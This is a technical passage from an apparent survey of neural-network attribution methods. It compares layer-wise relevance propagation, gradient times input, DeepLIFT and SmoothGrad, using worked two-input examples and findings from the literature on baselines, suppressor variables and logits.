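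The composite nonetheless became a common recommendation. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, included it as a suggested "best practice". Sarpong and Commey say composites are more faithful in practice than any single rule, but warn that some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature that never affects the output. The flat rule can do this because it ignores the weights.

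### Choosing rules by their results

One argument for choosing rules by their results is that the theory allows many rules, so users need some other basis for choosing. The best rule may also depend on what they want to know. Binder, one of LRP's developers, argues in a set of slides that the definition of an explanation depends on the question and that "no method rules them all". A heatmap also has to be readable, and one covered in specks may be of little use even if every score is correct.

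The overview takes this reasoning furthest. It advises users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Sixt and Landgraf quote this advice and object that it lets the user choose any rule or root.

Users may choose rules that produce plausible heatmaps rather than faithful ones. Suppose a network recognizes horses by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. One rule highlights the watermark and another highlights the horse. Someone who chooses the more sensible-looking heatmap will pick the second and miss the fault the explanation should have revealed. Choosing by the share of relevance inside the horse's bounding box would also favour the second rule.

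Scores that don't depend on human expectations avoid some of this, but they can conflict. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) tested every combination of six values of γ across four groups of layers, with and without canonization, which rewrites a network in an equivalent form that suits LRP better. This made a total of 2 · 6⁴ = 2,592 settings. The effect of γ depended on the position of the layers and on the metric. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the choice with an evolutionary search for the parameters that maximize the metrics a user selects, so its results depend on that selection.

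Choosing rules by score is easier to defend when the test has a known answer and researchers make the choice before looking at the predictions they want to explain. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* comes close to this. It compared four kinds of rule on held-out graphs from synthetic benchmarks and kept the model fixed, so any difference between the explanations came from the rules. A rule that does well on synthetic graphs may do worse on real data, where the model may have learned something else. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) asks researchers to treat the rule for each layer as "a design choice that should be justified". At a minimum, that means reporting which rules they tried and how they chose among them, because a reader can't work this out from the final heatmap.

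## When do gradients and relevance propagation give the same answer?

Although Bach and colleagues designed LRP as an alternative to gradients, its basic rule gave the same scores for the example network as multiplying the gradient by the input. Two papers from 2016 proved that this is true of any network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, however deep.

### Gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, were among the first to propose this product as an explanation method. Gradient times input gives feature i the score

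x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The score estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming that the gradient stays constant as the feature moves to zero. For x2 in the example network, the estimate of −3 is exact. For x1 the estimate is 3, but the output falls by only 2, because the gradient changes before x1 reaches zero.

Heatmaps from gradient times input usually look sharper than saliency maps, but some of that sharpness comes from the image, because a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever its gradient. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) give this as one reason for the crisp heatmaps they obtained on clean digits. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness this explains in general.

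### How the activations cancel

The proof is easiest to follow over two layers. Take an input i, a hidden neuron j and the output neuron k, with activations a, weights w and totals z that include the biases. Under the basic rule, the relevance that reaches i by way of j is

(a_i·w_ij / z_j) · (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R(k)

LRP sets R(k) to the logit, which is z_k, so these two cancel. If j is active, the ReLU passes its total on unchanged. Then a_j equals z_j, and these cancel too, leaving

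a_i · w_ij · w_jk

By the chain rule, w_ij·w_jk is the rate at which the output changes with input i along this path. If j is inactive, a_j is zero and the path carries no relevance. The slope of the ReLU is also zero, so the path adds nothing to the gradient. Adding up the relevance from the paths through all hidden neurons therefore gives the input's value times its gradient.

The four paths of the example network show the cancellation in numbers:

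| Path | Basic LRP rule | Input times weights |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → f | (3/2)·(4/2)·2 = 6 | 3·1·2 = 6 |
| x1 → h2 → f | (3/2)·(−2/2)·2 = −3 | 3·1·(−1) = −3 |
| x2 → h1 → f | (−1/2)·(4/2)·2 = −2 | 1·(−1)·2 = −2 |
| x2 → h2 → f | (1/2)·(−2/2)·2 = −1 | 1·1·(−1) = −1 |

Both columns sum to 3 for x1 and −3 for x2.

Kindermans and colleagues extend the argument to any depth by induction. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, R(j) = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j. One layer further down, the basic rule gives

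R(i) = sum over j of (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j · ∂f/∂a_j

Again a_j / z_j is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others, so the sum is a_i · ∂f/∂a_i. The same pattern holds in each layer down to the input. Max-pooling preserves it, because LRP and the gradient both send everything to the largest value in each region.

The proof holds only if the denominators include the biases and the stabilizer ε is close to zero. Without the bias, z_j would no longer equal the activation. A larger ε shrinks the scores, as in the earlier example, where ε = 0.5 gave (1.92, −1.92).

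The proof also shows that messages can't grow without limit in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, because a neuron's relevance shrinks in proportion to its total. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that computing gradient times input directly avoids the unstable division.

In their 2015 digit experiments, Bach and colleagues used the basic rule without a stabilizer, so the heatmaps for their ReLU network were gradient times input, as were the scores they tested by pixel flipping. White pixels had the value −1, so a blank pixel's relevance score was its gradient with the sign reversed. The gap at the top of a 4 had positive relevance because darkening it would have lowered the network's output for "4".

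### A chain rule with one factor changed

For other activation functions, the ratio a_j / z_j doesn't reduce to 0 or 1. Ancona and colleagues keep it in the formula and obtain a general description of the epsilon rule with a negligible ε. LRP follows the ordinary chain rule, but with each activation function's slope g′(z) replaced by

g(z) / z

where g is the activation function, so the ratio is the neuron's output divided by its total. Multiplying the result by the input gives the LRP scores. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are equal, which gives the earlier proof as a special case.

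If the activation function f is zero at zero, the ratio f(z)/z is its average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2, tanh is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.07, but its average slope from zero is 0.48. The gradient passed back through such a neuron is therefore small, while LRP still passes back a good part of the signal. This makes LRP less prone to saturation than gradient times input in a tanh network.

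The formula also makes LRP easy to program, since standard software already applies the chain rule. Only the activation function has to change. In PyTorch this takes a few lines:

```
def activation(z):
    ratio = torch.tanh(z) / (z + 1e-9)
    return z * ratio.detach()

network(x)[target].backward()
scores = x * x.grad
```

The forward pass is practically unchanged, because z times the ratio is the usual output. `detach` makes PyTorch treat the ratio as a constant, so the backward pass uses the ratio instead of the slope. Ancona and colleagues published an equally short version for TensorFlow.

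Researchers have since applied this approach to language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that LRP and a newer variant, AttnLRP, can both be computed as gradient times input with a modified gradient. LXT, the existing AttnLRP library, had replaced the backward function of every layer. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* now describes changes to only three kinds of component: the activation function, the normalization layers and attention, whose multiplications need their own rules.

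The activation function in LXT's example is SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. The ratio of its output to its input is the sigmoid, which is always positive, but its slope is negative when z is below about −1.3. At z = −2 the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so LRP and the true gradient pass back signals of opposite sign through the same neuron.

### Euler's identity and the missing bias

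Gradient times input satisfies completeness in a ReLU network without biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every total and so doubles the output. More generally, f(k·x) = k·f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives Euler's identity:

x_1 · ∂f/∂x_1 + … + x_n · ∂f/∂x_n = f(x)

The example network would behave this way if h2 had no bias. At (3, 1), h2 would be 4 and the output 2·2 − 4 = 0, which is the sum of 3 and −3. With the bias of −2, the output is 2 at (3, 1) and stays at 2 when the input is doubled to (6, 2).

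Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show exactly what is missing. A bias acts like the weight of an extra input whose value is always 1, so it has a gradient too. In a ReLU network,

f(x) = sum of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + sum of b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

In the example network, raising the bias of h2 lowers the output at a rate of 1. The bias term is therefore −2·(−1) = 2, the same relevance the bias received under the basic LRP rule. Arras and colleagues suggest using the identity to check an LRP implementation. If all of a model's biases are set to zero, the relevance scores should sum to the logit.

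The bias terms can be large in real networks. Batch normalization subtracts a running average from each neuron's value, and this constant acts as a bias even if the layer has no bias parameter. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones. They propose showing the bias terms alongside the input terms, and for convolutional networks they add both into a single heatmap called FullGrad. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses the same decomposition and notes that input scores alone suffice only in a network without biases.

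Including the biases makes the sum correct, but it doesn't always help explain the role of the inputs. For the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the full decomposition attributes the whole output to the leading constant 1 and, like the gradient, assigns zero to x.

Biases can also make the scores jump. For the neuron ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 but 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the bias has a score of −10.

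### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid both problems. The method runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a baseline, which they call the reference. It then replaces each activation function's slope with a difference quotient:

(g(z) − g(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the neuron's total at the baseline. These quotients follow a chain rule just as slopes do, so a single backward pass is enough. The last step multiplies the result by x − x′, the difference between the input and the baseline, instead of by x. This version is called the Rescale rule.

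With a baseline of (0, 0), the example network gives the following values:

| Neuron | Total at baseline | Total at (3, 1) | Output at baseline | Output at (3, 1) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| h2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The total of h2 rose by 4, but only the second half of that rise had any effect. The modified gradient is

2·1·(1, −1) − 0.5·(1, 1) = (1.5, −2.5)

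and multiplying by (3, 1) gives scores of 4.5 and −2.5. They sum to 2, the difference between the output and the baseline output, and the bias receives nothing. The basic LRP rule gives the same scores for this network if it leaves the bias out of the denominator, because both hidden neurons output zero at the baseline.

DeepLIFT also handles the two difficult neurons. In the saturated network, as x goes from the baseline of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The change in output divided by the change in input is 0.5, so x receives the full score of 1. For ReLU(x − 10), the score of x rises from 0 without a jump and reaches 0.01 at x = 10.01.

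Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the practical difference on simulated DNA. They trained a network to recognize 200-letter sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG rather than just one. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. DeepLIFT's developers chose this single example, though the correct answer was known in advance.

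The scores depend on the baseline, and zero is not always suitable. For DNA, the 2017 paper recommends the expected frequency of each letter, or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. Gradient times input also has a baseline, since multiplying by x amounts to comparing the input with zero. Users can overlook this baseline because they never have to choose it.

When a network computes the smaller of two positive inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, even though both determine the result. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately to reveal such dependencies. They describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. The two removal orders for the example network gave (2, 0)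 and (5, −3), so the Shapley values are their average, (3.5, −1.5), which is not very close to (4.5, −2.5). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually comes close to Integrated Gradients with less computation.

### Where the equality ends

The table below compares the three factors for several activation functions. The DeepLIFT column applies when the neuron's total is 0 at the baseline. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

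| Activation function | Total z | Slope (gradient) | Output / total (LRP) | Difference quotient (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SiLU | −2 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

LRP and DeepLIFT give identical scores when the network has no biases, its activation functions output zero for zero input, and DeepLIFT uses a zero baseline. If such a network uses only ReLU activations, gradient times input also gives the same scores.

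The sigmoid breaks this pattern because it outputs 0.5 at zero. Dividing 0.5 by a total z near zero gives a very large number with the same sign as z. Between z = −0.01 and z = 0.01, the LRP factor jumps from about −50 to 50, while the sigmoid rises by only 0.005. In tests on digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and a few pixels received most of the relevance. This is consistent with the 2015 paper, which called for activation functions that are zero at zero, and shows that the condition matters.

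The choice of propagation rule can also make the two methods disagree. Under the z-plus rule, a neuron divides its relevance by the sum of its positive contributions alone. For h1 at (3, 1), that sum is 3 while the activation is 2, so the two no longer cancel, and the rule ignores the negative weight to x2. The resulting scores are (2, 0). If the rule were a form of gradient times input, dividing these scores by the inputs would give the gradient. The result is (0.67, 0), but the network has only four gradients, one for each combination of active neurons: (1, −3), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). None of the non-zero gradients even points in the same direction as (0.67, 0). The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives scores of (5, −5), which become (1.67, −5) after the same division. This has the same direction as (1, −3), but it is not one of the four gradients either.

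Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) make the same distinction in *When Explanations Lie*, classifying the basic rule as a gradient method and the z-plus and alpha-beta rules as modified backpropagation.

LRP code can make the two methods look more alike than they are. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) on implementing LRP applies the gamma rule by calling PyTorch's gradient function one layer at a time, on a copy of the layer with altered weights. Each call computes a true gradient of the altered layer, but the final scores are not gradient times input for the original network.

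### Is LRP the more general principle?

Bach and colleagues called LRP "a more general principle" than derivative-based methods because its formulas don't need smooth or differentiable neurons. This is still true of LRP's definition. The conservation constraints allow many rules, most of which are not gradients of the network. They also apply to models with discontinuous steps, including the bag-of-words classifiers in their paper.

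Their stronger claim, that derivatives at the explained point are "not useful" for dividing up a prediction, has held up less well. The gradient alone is not a decomposition, but in a ReLU network, multiplying it by the input gives exactly the basic rule's decomposition. Their objection that a function's slope has no direct relation to its value also applies to the basic rule. Adding 10 to the example network's output leaves the gradient unchanged, and it also leaves the basic rule's scores unchanged because the rule assigns all of the extra 10 to the new output bias.

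The basic rule also shares the gradient's weaknesses. Kohlbrenner and colleagues could attribute its poor result on VGG-16 to shattered gradients because applying the basic rule throughout that network is the same as computing gradient times input. Samek and colleagues also object that, in a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input corresponds to a Taylor expansion around a point close to zero. That point is usually far from the input, and they blame this distance for spurious negative scores. Several of them helped develop LRP, so their objection is in effect an argument for its other rules over its first one. The gradient can't justify those other rules, so they need other evidence.

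## What do these methods assume about the model and its inputs?

People who use gradients or LRP usually make four assumptions: that one score per feature is enough, that an input of zero means the feature is absent, that a model's weights show which part of the data is informative, and that the logit is the right output to explain. Each assumption can fail in an example with only two inputs. Because the basic LRP rule amounts to gradient times input in a ReLU network, an assumption that fails for one method often fails for the other.

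### One score per feature

Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, f = min(x1, x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting both to zero also lowers it by only 1. If each score has to equal the effect of removing that feature, both scores must be 1. They then sum to 2, so they can't also sum to the effect of removing both features, which is 1.

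Ancona and colleagues generalize this with a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if the scores in every set of n features sum to the drop in output from setting those features to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. They prove that gradient times input, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can satisfy the property for every n only if the model is linear. The obstacle is interaction between features, which also kept the example network's removal scores from adding up.

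In some models, the inputs barely interact. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each word contributed nearly independently of its context. All the methods gave equivalent scores, which predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly.

Reading gradient times input or LRP scores as contributions assumes that the features' effects add up. This assumption matters less for a plain gradient, because the effects of small changes to several features do add up at a smooth point, so one rate per feature is enough. At a kink, even small changes don't add up. For the minimum of x1 and x2 at (1, 1), raising either input alone by 0.1 has no effect, but raising both raises the output by 0.1. The scores at a kink can also depend on how the function is written. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, so at (1, 1)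 gradient times input gives (1, 0) for x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and (0, 1) for x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), although both formulas compute the minimum.

One reply is to score combinations of features as well. For the minimum, a score of 1 for the pair and 0 for each input alone fits all three removals. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a framework that detects and scores interactions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to combinations of features. However, an image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a method has to select a few, and a heatmap has no natural way to show them.

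### Zero as absence

Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule implicitly use a zero baseline, which Ancona and colleagues call "reasonable, although arbitrary". Many networks give an output near zero when the input is all zeros, but a zero can also be a real measurement, and the input alone doesn't show whether a zero means that a feature is absent or that it was measured as zero.

Suppose someone stores the data for the example network with 1 added to every value. The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 2). To compensate, the bias of h2 changes from −2 to −4, while h1 needs no change because the two added ones cancel. Both hidden neurons still output 2 and the network still outputs 2. The scores, however, may change:

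| Method | Original input (3, 1) | Shifted input (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP rule | (3, −3) | (4, −6) |
| Removal, one input set to zero | (2, −3) | (2, −6) |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | (4.5, −2.5) | (6.67, −4.67) |
| DeepLIFT, baseline shifted with the data | (4.5, −2.5) | (4.5, −2.5) |

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change when the inputs are shifted and the network is adjusted to give the same output, a requirement they call input invariance. To test it, they trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the first layer's biases. The two networks gave the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3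 per cent.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient times input and the basic LRP rule did not. These last two methods give no score to inputs of zero, which are the background in the first coding and the brightest parts of the strokes in the second, where the background does get a score. Integrated Gradients gave different heatmaps with a baseline of zeros but identical ones with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black moved with the data. PatternAttribution, a variant of LRP that learns its root points from training data, also gave identical heatmaps. Averaging over noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad made no difference, since the average behaves like the underlying method.

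Kindermans and colleagues then used shifts that differed from pixel to pixel. When they added a chequerboard to every digit, it appeared in the heatmaps of Integrated Gradients even with the black baseline, which uses a single value for the whole image. They could also choose the heatmap in advance. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the shifted input, so one can solve for the shift that produces any desired scores:

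shift = desired score / gradient − original input

For the example network, the shift (2, −2.67) turns the scores (3, −3) into (5, 5), so x2 appears to support the output as much as x1. In the experiment, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmaps, and limited it so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with gradient times input, the basic LRP rule and Integrated Gradients, but not with PatternAttribution.

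A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues are more concerned about sound and text, where a misleading attribution may not look odd. The attack requires control over both data preparation and the model's first layer, but a model's supplier may have that control.

These scores can be defended as correct for a different baseline. A baseline of (0, 0) in the shifted data corresponds to (−1, −1) in the original data, so the scores differ as they would after any other change of baseline. On this view, the mistake is failing to state the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that standardizing the data in a way that undoes the shift restores the original scores, but they point out that this deals only with shifts someone has anticipated.

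The assumption therefore applies to gradient times input but not to the plain gradient. It applies to LRP only through the rule for the first layer, because all later layers receive the same activations before and after the shift. The w-squared rule ignores the input values, so the shift does not affect it. The z-B rule gives the same scores as long as the lowest and highest pixel values in its formula shift too. However, the test is not demanding, since guided backpropagation passes it even though its heatmaps hardly depend on the class.

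### Weights and signal

It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign that the feature carries information. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show that this can be wrong even for a linear model. Let y be the quantity to predict and ε an unrelated disturbance, which they call a distractor:

x1 = y + ε

x2 = ε

The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, because x1 − x2 = y. On its own, x2 contains no information about y, but its weight is as large as that of x1 because subtracting x2 removes the disturbance. If the disturbance in x1 were twice as strong, the weights would have to be (1, −2), and x2 would have the larger gradient in magnitude even though the signal would still be only in x1. The weights do show which features contain the signal if the disturbances in different features are unrelated, because no choice of weights can then cancel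 them.

With y = 1 and ε = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), and both gradient times input and the basic LRP rule give (4, −3). The signal contributes (1, 0) to these scores and the distractor contributes (3, −3). The distractor's scores sum to zero, so they don't affect the output, but they still appear in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of the basic rule's heatmaps to this effect.

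The z-plus rule happens to give the ideal scores of (1, 0) here. But suppose the disturbance enters the second input with the opposite sign, so x2 = −ε and the weights are (1, 1). With y = 4 and ε = −3, the input is (1, 3), and the z-plus rule gives scores of 1 and 3. The rule assigns three quarters of the output to a feature that carries no information about y, so LRP depends on the assumption just as gradients do.

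### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

The weights alone can't show where the signal lies, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate it from data. For a linear neuron with output y, they compute a pattern, which measures how each input varies with the output:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the first example, x1 varies with y and x2 does not, so the pattern is (1, 0). A neuron followed by a ReLU gets a separate pattern for the inputs that activate it, because its weights need to cancel only the distractors present in those inputs.

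PatternNet runs a backward pass like the gradient's but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern, which gives an estimate of the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of weight and pattern to show how much each part of the signal contributed. For the input (4, 3), it gives the scores (1, 0). It is a form of deep Taylor decomposition in which the data determine the root. In this example, the root is (3, 3), which contains only the disturbance.

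Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could predict the neuron's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder should be a poor predictor. Using the weights as the estimate worked to some extent in the first layer, but was not much better than using a random direction in the higher layers. The patterns did better in every layer. This suggests that much of the computation in deep networks goes into cancelling distractors, though the comparison somewhat favours patterns because their formula comes from the same criterion.

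A second test covered the whole network by replacing patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. PatternAttribution with the separate ReLU patterns made the predicted probability fall fastest by a wide margin. The simpler linear pattern did worse than the basic LRP rule, even though it had done better than the weights on individual neurons. Good estimates for single neurons therefore don't guarantee a good explanation of the network. The test didn't include a composite of LRP rules.

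### True to the model or to the data

Defenders of the older methods can reply that x2 does matter to the model, since setting it to zero at (4, 3) changes the output from 1 to 4. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made this distinction for Shapley values and concluded that the right choice depends on the application. One choice worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. By the same reasoning, someone debugging the two-input model should want to see x2, but a scientist looking for features related to y should not.

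Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, doubt that users distinguish between features the model uses and features related to the outcome. They call a feature that improves the prediction without being related to the outcome a suppressor variable, and give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. A high score for age could then lead a doctor to think that age affects the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to sex to remove its influence from other features, and the score doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or correcting.

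Tests that remove features can't settle whether a suppressor variable should get a non-zero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a two-feature classifier with correlated noise. The gradient gave the suppressor a non-zero score and the pattern gave it zero. Pixel flipping, which removes features, also treated the suppressor as important, so the pattern would score worse on such a test for giving it zero.

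Patterns can also miss informative features because they relate each feature to the output separately. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a target equal to the product of two independent features. They use the values 0 and 1, for which each feature alone is still informative, but the example works with −1 and 1. With those values, neither feature alone is informative about the target, so a linear pattern gives both a score of zero, even though together they determine the target.

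When a method considers features together, it again assigns importance to suppressors. In Martin and Haufe's main example, a blood glucose reading rises by 40 units with diabetes and by 0.4 units for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast. A breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrate can therefore account for a high reading as well as diabetes can, so Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe argue that only causal knowledge can rule out the absurd conclusion that the breakfast protects the patient. For most image and text models, nobody has such knowledge in a usable form.

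### The logit as the thing to explain

Most of the methods start from a logit, but the logits of a classifier are not fully determined by its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. In the softmax, every term is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / (exp(S_1 + g) + exp(S_2 + g) + …) = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + …)

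Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g. Since g can be any differentiable function, this change can be any vector at a given input.

Suppose the example network has a second class whose logit is always 0, and we add g = −x1 + 3·x2 to both logits. The new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. At (3, 1), g is 0, so even the logits keep their values of 2 and 0. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (1, −3) to (0, 0), so gradient times input gives both features a score of zero. The basic LRP rule also gives both features a score of zero and assigns the whole output of 2 to the bias.

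This freedom affects gradients and LRP whenever they start from a single logit, but not the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues, which use the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret say it also affects their own earlier method, FullGrad.

Training with the usual loss does not determine g, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Yet the gradients of real networks show recognizable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. Its gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class and look structured to the extent that this model fits the data.

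They tested this by training four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which pushes the hidden model towards the real distribution of images. Another used anti-score-matching, which pushes it away, and a third penalized large gradients. To check the hidden models, they generated images by following each network's gradients from random inputs and had an independently trained classifier label the images.

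| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. Accuracy held up best with score matching and the gradient penalty, and worst with anti-score-matching. Surprisingly, when they used each version's gradients to choose pixels for the standard network, those from the score-matched and penalized networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that a logit's gradient partly describes the images rather than the network's decision. It is also a reason to be cautious about the test, since an attribution can do well on it without coming from the network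 being explained.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining single logits, or at least recommend doing so only for networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless define the function to be explained as a logit in their 2026 survey, while Nielsen and colleagues allow either a logit or a probability. One practical reason to use logits is that the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident. The training loss is not a safe alternative, even though it depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 can change a gradient entry by 10 if it oscillates fast enough.

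Such changes are possible, but ordinary training may not produce them, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why trained networks have the gradients they do. Explaining the difference between two logits can remove the effect of g, which cancels in the subtraction. In the example, this restores the gradient (1, −3), but the user must choose which other class to compare with.

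## What do smoothing and averaging gradients change?

A gradient describes the model at a single point. It can jump when the input barely changes, and it can be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect. Averaging gradients over many points helps with both problems. SmoothGrad averages over points scattered around the input, and Integrated Gradients averages over points on a line from a baseline to the input.

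### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that saliency maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They changed a photograph in small steps into a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. They reasoned that the average gradient over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one of them.

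SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum of the gradients of f at x + ε_1, …, x + ε_n

Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per feature, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

In the example network, moving from (0.9, 1) to (1.1, 1) switches both hidden neurons on, so the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −3). Now add noise with σ = 1 to each input. The neurons' totals then vary with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. At (0.9, 1) both totals are −0.1 without noise, so each neuron is active in 47 per cent of the noisy copies, and the average gradient is

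0.47·2·(1, −1) − 0.47·(1, 1) = (0.47, −1.42)

allowing for rounding. At (1.1, 1) each neuron is active in 53 per cent of the copies, which gives (0.53, −1.58). The jump has become a small step.

This average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Let f̃(x) be the average output over all possible noisy copies of x:

f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

A small change to x moves every noisy copy by the same amount. The average output therefore changes at the average of the copies' rates:

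gradient of f̃(x) = E[gradient of f(x + ε)]

Sarpong and Commey state that averaging and taking the gradient can be done in either order, provided the gradient does not grow too fast. ReLU networks meet this condition because their gradients are bounded. With a finite number of copies, SmoothGrad only estimates the blurred gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explicitly distinguishes this estimate from the exact value.

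SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model, so it is faithful to the original only where the two behave similarly. At (0.9, 1), the example network outputs 0, while its blurred version outputs about 0.52. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) finds that many explanation methods explicitly or implicitly use a smooth substitute for the original model.

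The identity also fails if we take absolute values before averaging, as some versions do. At (3, 1) with σ = 1, the ordinary average is (0.92, −2.76), but the average of the absolute values is (1.07, 2.76). The score for x1 rises because its gradient is negative in a few copies, and these negative values no longer lower the average.

### Noise level and number of copies

The choice of σ decides how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes. The table gives the exact averages for the example network.

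| σ | At (0.9, 1) | At (1.1, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| 0.1 | (0.24, −0.72) | (0.76, −2.28) | (1, −3) |
| 1 | (0.47, −1.42) | (0.53, −1.58) | (0.92, −2.76) |
| 10 | (0.50, −1.49) | (0.50, −1.51) | (0.56, −1.67) |

Adding a little noise leaves much of the jump in place, but adding a lot gives every input nearly the same scores, so they hardly explain an individual prediction. Baehrens and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they widened the kernels in their Parzen window approximation.

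For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking heatmaps with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level differed between images. Noise of this size pushes some pixels in the noisy copies outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid copies add further noise, and puts its share at up to 12.6 per cent.

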